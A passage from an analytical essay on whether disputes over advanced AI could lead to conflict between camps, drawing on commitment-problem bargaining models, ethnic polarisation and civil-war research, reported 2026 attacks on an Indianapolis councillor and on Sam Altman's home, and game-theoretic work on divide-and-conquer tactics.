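But the Cosmists would not keep the deal. This year they can give up everything, worth 1. From next year they could go to war and expect 0.8 × 9 − 1 = 6.2, so they will not accept less than 6.2 of the remaining 9. The Terrans can therefore count on at most 1 now and 2.8 later, or 3.8 in total. Attacking gives them 5, so they attack.

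If the Terrans' chance falls only to 40%, the Cosmists could expect 0.6 × 9 − 1 = 4.4 from a later war, so they can credibly promise the Terrans up to 4.6 of the later prize. With this year's 1, the Terrans can get as much as 5.6 from peace, more than the 5 they would get from war now, so a deal is possible.

More generally, if the Terrans' chance of winning is *p* today and *q* later, war now yields them 10*p* − 1 and the best possible peace yields 1 + 9*q* + 1. The last 1 is the amount the Cosmists would concede to avoid the losses of a later war. When *p* is 0.6, no deal holds if *q* is below a third.

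Powell (2006) gives a general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem*: bargaining fails when what one side could gain by force grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, they save 2. If the Terrans' chance falls to 20%, the value of war to the Cosmists rises from 3 to 6.2. That increase of 3.2 is more than 2, so there is war. If the Terrans' chance falls to 40%, the increase is 1.4, which is less than 2. Powell finds the same mechanism in other researchers' models of coups and long civil wars, so it can apply to camps within one country.

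The Terrans in this example might attack even if they didn't fear extermination. As Fearon points out, a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. A camp might reason this way if it believed that AI companies would soon be too rich and powerful for any government to regulate, and thought this bad enough to justify a war.

The death toll that de Garis predicts makes his forecast of war less plausible. If each side loses 2 from war instead of 1, the Terrans can expect 4 from attacking and up to 4.8 from peace, even with only a 20% chance of winning later. Each side would lose far more than 2 in a war that killed billions. The Terrans might still start one if they thought that artilects would kill everybody anyway, or if they underestimated the resistance. Both are true in his story, where the Terrans fear extinction and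 plan a quick purge that turns into a war.

### Can the camps split the difference?

The dispute between the Terrans and Cosmists seems hard to settle by compromise, because either someone builds an artilect or nobody does. Fearon considers disputes of this kind, with abortion as a possible example, but doubts that they explain many wars, because the two sides can usually take turns or trade concessions on other issues. Powell argues that a bargain exists even when they can't. If the Terrans have a 60% chance of winning a war, the two camps could instead hold a lottery that gives the Terrans a 60% chance of getting a ban on artilects. Each side would have the same chances as in the war, without the destruction. But the loser of the lottery would want to break the agreement, so this too is a commitment problem.

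The camps could also separate. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarises an earlier version of the forecast, in which the Cosmists leave Earth and build their artilects in space. The roboticist Hans Moravec had suggested that a similar separation would keep the peace for a while, but de Garis expected the Terrans to chase the Cosmists and try to destroy them. That makes sense on the logic above, because even if the departing Cosmists sincerely promised to leave Earth alone, they couldn't promise it on behalf of the machines they were going to build.

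The Cosmists' preparations add another danger, which is that each camp might gain by striking first. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. In the example above, no peace would hold if striking first, rather than being struck first, raised a camp's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. Fearon doubts that this problem often causes wars by itself. He finds no sign that European leaders in July 1914 thought it made war inevitable, even though they seem to have greatly overrated the advantage of striking first.

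### What verification and slower progress would change

Slower progress in AI helps the camps reach peace because the Terrans get more of the prize while they are still strong. Suppose their chance of winning still falls from 60% to 20%, but only after they have received half of the prize. Attacking today still yields them 5, but the best possible peace now yields 5 + 5 × 0.2 + 1 = 7, so the two camps can make a deal.

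Verification lets each side check whether the other is keeping an agreement, for example by inspecting data centres. The Cosmists might welcome a limit on their own machines, because a rising power that holds itself back gives its rival less reason to attack. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, and he thinks this served the same purpose. If a limit on AI kept the Terrans' chance at 40%, peace would be possible, provided they could detect cheating early enough. The Cosmists have a reason to comply if inspectors can find a secret data centre while the Terrans' chance is still 60%, but if inspectors find it after the chance has fallen to 20%, the Terrans can do little about it.

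Good inspections would not have solved every such problem. Before 1914, Austria feared that as Russia's army grew, Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Fearon argues that a Russian promise to hold back would have been worthless even if Austria could have monitored it, because a stronger Russia could have broken it openly and Austria would have had to accept that. An agreement on AI is more likely to work if it limits the machines themselves, not just what their owners promise to do with them.

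Permanent checks are expensive, and Powell shows that a side may attack to avoid a lasting expense even when it could deter its rival. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried about having to stay ready for a Soviet attack indefinitely. Eisenhower wrote that the cost would drive America either to war or into "some form of dictatorial government". In the 40% case, peace is better for the Terrans than war by at most 0.6. If inspections cost them more than that, they would again prefer to attack.

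Checks would also help with Fearon's other main explanation of war, which is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to mislead the other about it. An AI company might exaggerate its progress to investors and play it down to a frightened public. The Terrans could then attack because they wrongly believed they had only a few months left.

The models leave out police and courts, which matter a great deal inside a country because a well-run government can enforce agreements between camps and punish whichever one attacks. Fearon is writing about states, which have no authority above them to enforce a bargain. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his argument to states racing to develop superintelligence.

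This protection has limits. One Congress can't bind the next, as Powell notes, so a camp that wins a law against dangerous AI may lose it after an election. The camps may also be fighting for control of the government itself. In de Garis's scenario, a world government could have guaranteed a deal between Terrans and Cosmists, but the Terrans seize it to start the killing. And if AI made a company more powerful than the state, the state could no longer force it to keep its promises.

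Some historical evidence supports the idea that fear of decline leads to war, though most of it concerns states. The historian A.J.P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon, who quotes him, is more cautious. He thinks that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives rarely cause a war on their own.

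Even a good theory of this kind may not predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* compares explaining why one war happened to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The commitment problem makes de Garis's first strike understandable and identifies conditions that would make one more likely, but it gives no reason to expect a war in any particular decade.

### How to measure division

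De Garis's belief that an even split is the most dangerous has a counterpart in economics. Civil war researchers use two kinds of index to describe how a population is divided.

Fractionalisation is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups. It equals 1 minus the sum of *s*² over all the groups, where *s* is each group's share of the population. It is highest when there are many small groups.

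Polarisation indices are highest when there are two large groups. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed one for incomes. For every pair of groups *i* and *j*, it multiplies *i*'s share of the population, raised to the power 1 + α, by *j*'s share and by the distance between the two groups. It then adds up the results and multiplies the total by a constant. The number α determines how much extra weight large groups get. If α were zero, the formula would be an ordinary measure of inequality.

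The distance between two ethnic groups is hard to measure, so Marta Reynal-Querol's index treats every pair of groups as equally distant. With α set to 1, the formula becomes 4 times the sum of *s*²(1 − *s*), which ranges from 0 to 1. In *Discrete polarization and the measurement of potential ethnic conflict* (2004), Reynal-Querol and Montalvo also derive this index from a model in which groups spend resources competing for a prize.

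| How the population is divided | Fractionalisation | Reynal-Querol index |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Guatemala: 55%, 42% and 3% | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Ten equal groups | 0.90 | 0.36 |

In the last two rows, a country with ten equal groups is far more fractionalised than one with a 90/10 split, but the two are equally polarised. No group in the first country is large enough to take on the rest alone, and the minority in the second is heavily outnumbered. De Garis's audiences would score between 0.96 and 1 on polarisation, where the maximum is 1.

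### What the civil war studies found

In *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars* (2005), Montalvo and Reynal-Querol applied both indices to ethnic groups in 138 countries between 1960 and 1999. They divided the years into five-year periods and tested which features of a country were associated with civil war. Polarisation had a statistically significant effect, even after they accounted for income, population, mountains, exports and democracy, while fractionalisation did not.

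The average country scored 0.51 for ethnic polarisation. A country one standard deviation higher, at 0.75, had a 67% higher probability of civil war. At Guinea's score of 0.84, the probability was almost double the average country's. The results for religious polarisation were less consistent.

*Ethnicity and Conflict* (Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, 2012) extended the work to 2008 and took account of how far apart groups are, measured by the distance between their languages. It counted any conflict with the government that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. The probability of conflict in a five-year period rose from about 13% for a country at the 20th percentile of polarisation to about 29% for one at the 80th. Unlike the earlier study, it also found an effect of fractionalisation, with the probability rising from about 12% to 25% between the same percentiles.

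Esteban and colleagues argue that the way social divisions affect conflict depends on what people are fighting for. Some prizes are public, such as deciding which religion or ideology rules the country, because the winner's choice affects everyone. The theory predicts that polarisation matters most for these. Other prizes are private, such as oil revenue, which the winners divide among themselves. Small groups then have an advantage because each member gets a larger share, so fractionalisation matters more. The researchers tested this by using autocracy as a sign of public prizes and oil reserves as a sign of private ones, and the results fitted the theory.

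A ban on artilects would be a public prize, because both Cosmists and Terrans would have to live under it. If camps fought over whether to build advanced AI, this work suggests two large camps would fight harder than ten small ones. But the theory assumes the groups are already in conflict and predicts only how intense the conflict will be. The main results of both studies also concern whether a civil war was under way in a given period, so part of the effect may come from wars lasting longer in polarised countries rather than from more wars starting.

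Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, challenge the view that ethnic and religious hatred is the root cause of most civil wars. They found that ethnic or religious diversity had no significant effect on the risk of civil war, and they put more weight on weak governments. They treat low income per person as a sign that a state lacks money, administrators, police and soldiers, which gives rebels a better chance of winning.

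Fearon and Laitin's result contradicts the other two studies less than it seems to. It is about fractionalisation, and Montalvo and Reynal-Querol also found that fractionalisation had no effect. Esteban and colleagues found that poorer countries had more conflict, even after accounting for ethnic divisions. Polarisation may make people more willing to fight, while a weak state makes it easier for them to do so. A rich country with a strong government would then be at low risk even if it were badly divided over AI.

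### Camps without territory

All of this evidence is about ethnic and religious groups, which differ from camps of opinion in ways that matter for war. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol distinguished ethnic groups partly by how long they had lived with little intermarriage. Most people stay in such a group all their lives. Opinions on AI are much less stable. In the Annenberg surveys, the same people gave noticeably different answers a few months apart.

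The Reynal-Querol index gives an odd result when applied to opinions because it ignores how far apart the groups are. If the Americans who were positive, negative, mixed or unsure about AI's impact in Annenberg's second wave were treated as four groups, the index would be 0.82, almost the same as Guinea's. But the people who gave the mixed answer are closer to both sides than the two sides are to each other, so they are not a third camp. The original Esteban-Ray formula takes distance into account. Two equal camps at opposite ends of a scale would score five times as high as two equal camps a fifth of the scale apart.

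Many ethnic groups also have a region where they are the majority and leaders whom members already follow. People who oppose AI live among people who use it and have no border to defend. They have no army, so to fight a government they would need to recruit, pay and hide soldiers, and the police could easily find out.

Opponents of AI who fear for their livelihoods may resemble a social class more than an ethnic group. Esteban and colleagues report that early attempts to link civil conflict to economic inequality generally produced ambiguous or insignificant results. They suggest that poor people may resent the rich but lack the means to organise a successful revolt. Workers who lost their jobs to AI would have the same difficulty, while the companies they blamed grew richer.

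People do sometimes fight over ideas. Esteban and colleagues mention China and undivided Korea as places that had conflicts despite little ethnic division. In both, communists fought anti-communists. De Garis likens the artilect question to the dispute over who should own capital, which led to the Cold War. But a shared ideology was not enough to let either side in China and Korea fight a war. Both sides also had armies and held territory.

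Changeable opinions can make peace easier, because a camp that can win people over has less need to use force. But they can also create a commitment problem. Suppose most opponents of AI are old, and their grandchildren grow up with AI companions and don't see why anyone objects to them. The opponents would expect to lose every future election. A few of them might decide to act while they still had enough supporters, for much the same reason as a declining state.

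The risk would be greater if the camps came to align with governments. Unlike a group united only by opinion, an American state has territory, a police force and National Guard units. Some states and the federal government already disagree over whether states may regulate AI, and in 2026 they were still contesting the question through bills and executive orders.

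## Violence over AI so far

De Garis expected the war over AI to start with assassinations and sabotage. The closest events so far were two attacks in the United States in April 2026. Somebody shot at a city councillor's home and, four days later, a man allegedly tried to firebomb an AI executive's home. Neither attack injured anyone.

### The shooting in Indianapolis

At about 12:45 a.m. on Monday 6 April, someone fired through the front door of Ron Gibson, a Democrat on the Indianapolis city council, while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Some reports say Sunday because it happened overnight. The attacker left a note that read "No data centers". Fox News' *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* (2026) reports about 13 shots. Gibson said there were at least 15, according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*.

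Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning a site in Gibson's district for a $500 million data centre, which he supported. Neighbourhood residents had protested against it for months. Some feared more pollution in a place that had already suffered from a lead facility, as Wu reports in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician who found ‘No data centers’*.

The police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident", and the FBI joined the investigation. Neither named a suspect in the days that followed. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, implies that one of Gibson's constituents did it but doesn't identify anyone. The note gives a motive but doesn't show where the attacker lived or whether anyone helped.

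### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on Friday 10 April, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters three miles away and told security guards that he would burn it down and kill everyone inside. Police arrested him there and say they found a jug of kerosene.

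Prosecutors say the man charged in the attack on Sam Altman's home was carrying a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction" and threatened Altman and other AI executives. Its author wrote that someone who urged others to kill "must lead by example", according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026).

California has charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, which could mean life in prison. He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with an explosive and possessing an unregistered destructive device. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had earlier called the incident "a property crime, at best", according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*.

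The latest hearing with a published account took place on 8 July. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), but that his lawyers were not then seeking it. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge set 19 August for a preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

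If Ward is right, the attack is weaker evidence of hostility between camps, because someone who is psychotic may attack whoever he has been reading about, whether or not that person is connected to AI. But illness and politics can both contribute. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, Ward also said her client had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, so his concern about AI may have begun before the crisis.

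The police have also looked for a possible accomplice. A young woman called Moreno-Gama's hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout, and four days later a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to him. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) also reports that he spent one night in Redding, in northern California, for reasons the authorities have not explained. The caller could have been a friend who knew nothing about the attack. Even if she did help, a conspiracy of two people is far smaller than an armed camp.

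### Cases with a weaker link to AI

Early on Sunday 12 April, someone in a moving car fired a shot outside Altman's home. The Week's *AI*, a round-up of press comment, lists this as one sign that the backlash against AI had turned violent. But the police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge (firing a gun recklessly), and The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* mentions no motive connected with AI. Without such a motive, the shot shouldn't count as violence over AI.

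In June the FBI announced that it had stopped a plot to attack a martial arts event outside the White House with explosive drones. Abrams includes the plot in a trend of violence against technology because an affidavit alleges that one suspect had recently been in contact with a religious, anti-government group that complained about data centres' water use. This was one of the group's several grievances, and the suspect's contact with the group is very weak evidence of the motive for the plot.

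In Germany, a far-left group called Vulkangruppe ("volcano group") sabotaged a Tesla factory in 2024 and called Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, a "techno-fascist". The saboteurs were organised and shared a name and a cause, so this looks more like the work of a camp than either American attack in April did. But the target was a car factory, and the group's quarrel was more with Musk and what he stands for than with AI.

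### What researchers of extremism think drives it

Mauro Lubrano, who wrote *Stop the Machines*, finds anti-technology extremism among anarchists who want to bring down the state by direct attacks, eco-extremists who fight on behalf of wild nature, and eco-fascists who combine environmentalism with racism. They want different societies, but they all see technology as a "mega-machine" that props up the existing one and reduces people to cogs. On this view, regulating one part of the machine is pointless, and only destroying all of it would work. Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, argued much the same while mailing bombs to scientists and businesspeople.

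Lubrano's account fits Vulkangruppe well but the Altman case less well, at least from what prosecutors have released. Someone who believes that AI will kill everybody may have no objection to other technologies, such as cars or vaccines. Abrams argues that AI is now giving rise to its own extremist worldview and is no longer just another complaint for existing movements to use.

She develops this in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online*, published in November 2026 by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. She distinguishes extremists who ultimately want to destroy AI, or industry as a whole, from those who add hatred of technology to some other cause. She argues that social media posts can lead people with ordinary worries about AI towards either kind of violence, since existing extremist groups can also recruit by adopting those worries.

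The article relies on selected cases, so it can show that such a path exists but not how many people take it. It also cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This is the closest thing to survey evidence on the subject, but the association doesn't show that fear causes the support, because people who are generally angry or frightened might be prone to both. Also, far more people tell surveys that violence can be justified than ever commit it.

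The public record of Moreno-Gama's online activity is also ambiguous. About two years before the attack, he joined a forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. PauseAI says he had no role in the group and posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". The Week reports that he had also posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of a health insurance company. The Mangione case may therefore have influenced him at least as much as anything he read about AI.

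Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, has a broader framework, which Abrams summarises. He thinks AI creates grievances in three areas:

- the economy, as when a translator loses her clients
- the state and other institutions, as when people feel that AI companies have captured the government
- social and personal life, as when a father sees his son talking to a chatbot instead of his friends

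Two things make these grievances more dangerous. One is an "accountability gap", meaning it's hard to say who is responsible for a harm. The translator could blame the company that built the AI system, the clients who switched to it, or the government that allowed it, and each can blame the others. Veilleux-Lepage also describes a "tempo problem", in which the technology changes faster than laws or courts can respond.

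The accountability gap explains less about the April attacks than it might seem to. Gibson had publicly supported a particular building, so residents who opposed it knew whom to blame and could vote against him. Perhaps the gap leads people to attack whoever is visible, such as a famous chief executive. But if the theory predicts violence both when responsibility is clear and when it is obscure, the attacks are not evidence for or against it.

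Abrams emphasizes lost trust most. In 2025, only 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time. In a survey that Anthropic published in June 2026, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. People who expect neither the government nor the companies to listen may conclude that only violence will work. AI companies may add to the desperation by talking as if nobody can stop the technology, according to experts cited by Combs (2026) in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*. Leaders of these companies have also warned that AI could go very badly wrong.

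These explanations are plausible, but they apply to far too many people. More than four in five Americans did not express trust in the government or in AI companies, and almost none of them have attacked anybody. Distrust may partly motivate attackers, but something else must distinguish them from the people who share it and are not violent.

Abrams also says this violence is accelerating. She supports this with a handful of incidents from the spring of 2026 and some older examples, not with yearly counts. Two attacks in one week are alarming, but the timing could be chance, or the second attacker could have copied the first. To show a trend, researchers would need to count attacks with a stated anti-AI motive over several years, using the same rules throughout and leaving out cases like the shot from the car.

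### From lone attackers to an organised camp

For violence over AI to become a conflict between camps, attackers would have to find each other, fund their attacks and continue even after police arrest some of them. The other camp, or the state, would probably also have to retaliate in a way that drew more people into the conflict.

The evidence is strongest for recruitment, but it is still limited. The document attributed to Moreno-Gama urged others to kill, and some people online praised him as a hero. But online praise takes little commitment, and no evidence has emerged in either case that an organisation trained or directed an attacker. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, are the organisations that someone frightened of AI would be most likely to join, and both condemned the attack. Discord, which hosts PauseAI's forum, banned Moreno-Gama.

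A violent organisation would also need money for weapons, travel and places to hide. Nothing made public in the Altman case suggests that Moreno-Gama had a backer. His lawyer said he was working at a pizzeria and attending community college before the attack (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*), and the weapon he allegedly used is cheap. The AI super PACs have a lot of money, but they spend it on elections.

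Neither April attack is known to have led supporters of AI to attack its opponents in retaliation. Altman responded with a blog post in which he called fear of AI justified and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", as quoted in Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged*. Gibson went to a council meeting that same evening and said it was fine to disagree with him but never to threaten violence.

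The record therefore looks like scattered acts, and it is hard to identify two sides that could be at war. The two serious attacks don't seem to come from the same camp. Gibson's attacker left a note about data centres, a local grievance unrelated to human extinction. The document in the Altman case was about extinction, and its author might not have cared where data centres were built. There is no public evidence that the attackers knew each other.

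This could change faster than surveys of public opinion suggest, because a killing might have effects that a burnt gate did not. If the next firebomb killed a chief executive and the government banned every group the killer had ever posted in, thousands of peaceful campaigners would become members of illegal organisations. Most would probably give up, but the few who carried on would be meeting in secret with the people most willing to use force.

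### Watching the opponents of data centres

Federal prosecutors called the attack on Altman's home domestic terrorism, and an FBI official described it as planned and targeted. Both descriptions concern one man accused of a serious crime, but Abrams also cites reports that American law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a potential national security threat. The monitoring may mean only that officers read public posts, which is far from repression. Putting informers in residents' groups or charging people with terrorism for blocking a road would be much closer to it.

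There is a serious case for some monitoring. Attackers sometimes reveal their intentions beforehand, and the next attacker may aim better. Sabotage could also do more harm than before, because the armed forces now use AI in operations and the government relies on it for cybersecurity. The Justice Department has called Musk's AI company xAI "vital" to national security efforts, and Abrams accepts this may well be true.

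Opposition to data centres is a very poor clue to violence. The 44% of American adults who strongly opposed a local data centre in Annenberg's survey amount to more than 100 million people. If 20 of them were planning an attack, a method that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the others would still leave the police with about 10,000 innocent people to investigate, and no real method is nearly that accurate.

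Abrams recommends that police look narrowly for signs of violent intent, while politicians respond to the public's worries. Someone collecting the home addresses of AI executives deserves attention whatever their views on data centres. A narrow search would still miss some attackers and turn up many people who were joking. Before April, for example, talk of "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" might have looked like a tasteless joke.

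Abrams thinks it is a mistake to treat the problem purely as a matter of national security, and her argument about trust suggests how doing so could backfire. If residents who already suspect that the government works for AI companies found out that it was watching them for speaking at a planning meeting, some would stop going, and those who stayed angry would have one less peaceful way to be heard. The worry is reasonable, but Abrams offers no case in which monitoring led an opponent of AI to violence.

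Her own remedy has limits too. When she wrote in June, fourteen states were considering a pause on new data centres, and she thinks such measures could relieve some of the pressure. They might help with anger like that in Indianapolis, where residents wanted a particular building stopped. But a pause in Indiana would do little to reassure someone who believes AI is about to exterminate humanity if companies kept building in Texas.

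## How an outsider gains by dividing a group

Economists and legal scholars have worked out how an outsider can keep two groups from resisting together, even when both would be better off if they did.

### Two unions and an airline

Suppose an airline wants its pilots' and mechanics' unions to accept a pay cut. If both unions strike, the airline can't fly and drops the plan, and each union gets a payoff of 4. A union that accepts the cut gets 3, whatever the other does. A union that strikes alone loses the strike and its members' wages, and gets 0.

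Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Acting together is best for everybody, but acting alone is worse than not acting. Neither union gains by backing out if both plan to strike, or by striking alone if both plan to accept. Each union's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If the pilots think the mechanics will strike with probability *p*, a strike is worth 4*p* to them, and they will strike only if *p* is above 3/4.

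Now the airline offers the pilots 1.1 to accept the cut. Accepting is worth 4.1 to them, more than they could get from a successful strike, so they accept. The mechanics know they would be striking alone, so they accept too, without being paid, and the airline defeats both unions for 1.1. The pilots are slightly better off than if everybody had resisted, and the mechanics have lost 1.

A smaller payment is enough if the unions already doubt each other. If the pilots think there is an 80% chance that the mechanics will strike, a strike is worth 3.2 to the pilots, and any payment above 0.2 will buy them off.

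The airline may not have to pay anything. Suppose it promises the pilots 1.1 if they accept the cut and the mechanics strike. The pilots then do better by accepting, whatever the mechanics do. They get 4.1 instead of 4 if the mechanics strike, and 3 instead of 0 if they don't. The mechanics work this out and accept too, so the condition is never met and the airline pays nothing. This works only if the pilots believe the airline would pay and the mechanics know about the promise.

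A threat against one union has the same effect. If the pilots expect to lose 1.1 by striking, for example because the airline will sack their leaders, a joint strike is worth only 2.9 to them. They therefore accept the cut, and the mechanics then do the same.

Rumours change what the unions expect of each other without changing the payoffs. Suppose each union thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will strike, so both plan to strike. The airline then spreads a story that the pilots' leaders are negotiating in secret. If the mechanics' estimate falls to 70%, a strike is worth 2.8 to them and they give up. The pilots know the story is false, but if they think the mechanics believe it, they will give up too.

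Stopping the unions from talking keeps them from correcting such a story. It can also be enough to prevent a strike without any story. If neither union knows what the other will do, each might put the chance that the other will strike at one half, well below what it needs to strike itself.

### Temptation as well as doubt

Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) argue in *Divide and Conquer* that the phrase covers several related mechanisms that people often treat as one. They sort these mechanisms using two games, the stag hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each game, a third party does not play but suffers if the players cooperate. They consider how this outsider could prevent cooperation by sabotaging the players' communication, paying bribes or imposing penalties.

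In a stag hunt, a player gives in for safety. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player gives in because doing so leaves it better off whatever the other player does, though both would prefer that neither gave in. The airline's unions would face a prisoner's dilemma if a union that stayed at work could benefit from the other's strike and get 5. Reassuring the pilots that the mechanics will strike wouldn't help then, because it would make the pilots more certain of getting 5 by staying at work.

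If the same dispute comes up every year, the unions can still cooperate by each threatening never to strike again after the other lets it down. This works only if they care enough about the future. If they value each year at 60% of the year before, striking together every year is worth 10 to each of them. Letting the other down is worth 9.5 (5 this year and 4.5 for all the years after), so they keep striking. But a single payment of just over 0.5 would tempt one of them to stop. If they valued each year at 90% of the year before, the payment would have to be more than 8.

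Secrecy also helps the divider in this game. If the airline can hide its deal with the pilots, or blame the failure of a strike on something else, the mechanics may not know there is anyone to punish.

### When division does some good

Dividing a group can do more good than harm, even though the example invites sympathy for the unions. Posner and colleagues discuss when division raises or lowers social welfare, and the stag hunt gives a simple version of the test. The unions get 8 between them from a joint strike and 6 from giving in, so they lose 2 when divided. The bribe doesn't change the total, because it only moves money from the airline to the pilots. If the pay cut is worth 1.5 to the airline, it will pay a bribe of 1.1 to get it, although the unions lose more than the airline gains. If the cut is worth 5, perhaps because it saves the company from bankruptcy, the gains are larger than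 the losses, though the mechanics are still worse off.

Sometimes the public wants a group to stop cooperating. Firms in a cartel agree to keep prices high, and competition authorities break up cartels by promising leniency to the first firm that confesses.

Governments can also use division to enforce the law with few resources, an idea that *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (2021) examines. The American tax authority can audit fewer than 1% of returns a year, and the penalty for negligently underreporting income is 20% of the unpaid tax. This may be enough to deter the occasional cheat when nearly everyone pays, but if many people cheat, the auditors are overstretched and each cheat can expect to get away with it.

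Division could help an inspector who can prosecute only one of ten firms that dump waste. Dumping saves a firm 1 and the fine is 5. If all ten dump and she picks one at random, each faces an expected fine of 0.5, which is less than it saves, so they all keep dumping. But if she publishes a list and promises to prosecute the first firm on it that dumps, the firm at the top stops because it would be certain to be fined. The second firm then knows that she would prosecute it if it dumped, so it stops too, and so on down the list until all ten obey the law and she prosecutes nobody.

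### A ruler with no supporters

A ruler can use a similar threat to rob a whole country. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2003), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, set out to explain why some rulers who enrich themselves at everyone else's expense stay in power for decades. Their model has a ruler and two groups of producers, who might be cocoa farmers and cattle owners. It works like this:

1. The ruler taxes both groups and keeps the money. He also has income from natural resources and foreign aid.
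2. One group can propose to remove him. He falls only if the other group agrees, and democracy follows, in which the groups pay no tax and share the resource income equally.
3. Before the second group answers, the ruler makes it an offer. He will tax the group that made the proposal as hard as he can, and give the proceeds to the second group along with his other income.
4. If the second group prefers this to democracy, it refuses the proposal. The ruler survives, and the first group takes the punishment.
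5. Both groups foresee all this, so neither makes a proposal.

The ruler can therefore tax both groups heavily without paying the bribe or carrying out the punishment. A visitor would see no protests and might conclude that people were content. The ruler needs only enough money to win over one group once, rather than enough to keep both happy, and the same money protects him whichever group makes the proposal.

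The ruler can bribe short-sighted groups more easily because a bribe arrives at once, while the benefits of democracy are spread over many years. Suppose, for simplicity, that democracy would make each group better off by 3 a year and that the ruler can raise 6 for a bribe. A short-sighted group that counts each year as worth 40% of the year before values democracy at 5 and takes the bribe. A patient group that counts each year as worth 90% of the year before values democracy at 30, far more than the ruler can offer. The short-sighted people may be the group's leaders, who might not expect to hold their posts for long.

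Money from outside also helps the ruler, because he can offer it to whichever group he has to win over. Foreign aid is the clearest case, since the model assumes that only the ruler receives it and that it ends under democracy. Income from oil or diamonds differs because the groups would inherit it if they removed him. With the numbers above, an extra 2 a year from oil raises the bribe he can offer by 2. It also adds 1 a year to each group's share under democracy, which is worth about 1.7 to the short-sighted group and 10 to the patient one. The oil therefore makes the short-sighted group easier to bribe and the patient group harder. Acemoglu and colleagues find that resource income protects the ruler only if the groups aren't too patient.

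They also find that inequality between the two groups makes the ruler less secure. The more productive group loses most from his taxes and has most to gain from democracy, so it is harder for him to buy off. (The paper's abstract states the opposite, though the reason it gives fits the finding in the text.) They mention the cattle owners of Botswana and the sugar planters of Mauritius as possible examples, because their wealth and influence limited what politicians could take.

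The paper's main cases are Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the Congo for 32 years, and Rafael Trujillo, who ruled the Dominican Republic for 31. Both kept their subordinates insecure. In the first decade of Mobutu's rule, 29 of the 212 top leaders went straight from their posts to prison. But Mobutu often took people back. Nguza Karl-i-Bond was his foreign minister, then was sentenced to death for treason in 1977, and became prime minister in 1979. By 1981 he was in exile, where he published a book about the regime, and by 1985 he was Mobutu's ambassador to the United States. Trujillo made members of the Dominican congress sign their own resignations when they took office. Between 1942 and 1947 there were 139 resignations from the lower house, which had 42 seats.

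These stories show rulers rewarding and punishing people selectively, but they test the model only loosely. In the model the ruler never has to punish anyone, while Mobutu and Trujillo punished people constantly. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that adding uncertainty to the model would explain the difference, but they don't prove it. Trujillo also had opponents tortured and murdered, which might have kept him in power without any bribes. And he had neither great mineral wealth nor much foreign aid. Acemoglu and colleagues point instead to the country's poverty, which made support cheap to buy, and to the lack of an established elite who could have opposed him.

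### Taking victims one at a time

An outsider who attacks one group may not need to bribe another to stay out of the fight if the second group believes it is safe. In *First They Came for the Others* (2026), an attacker moves against one victim, who can fight or surrender, while a bystander decides whether to help. The victim surrenders unless it expects help. The bystander helps if the attack convinces it that its own risk of being next is high enough to make a joint fight worthwhile.

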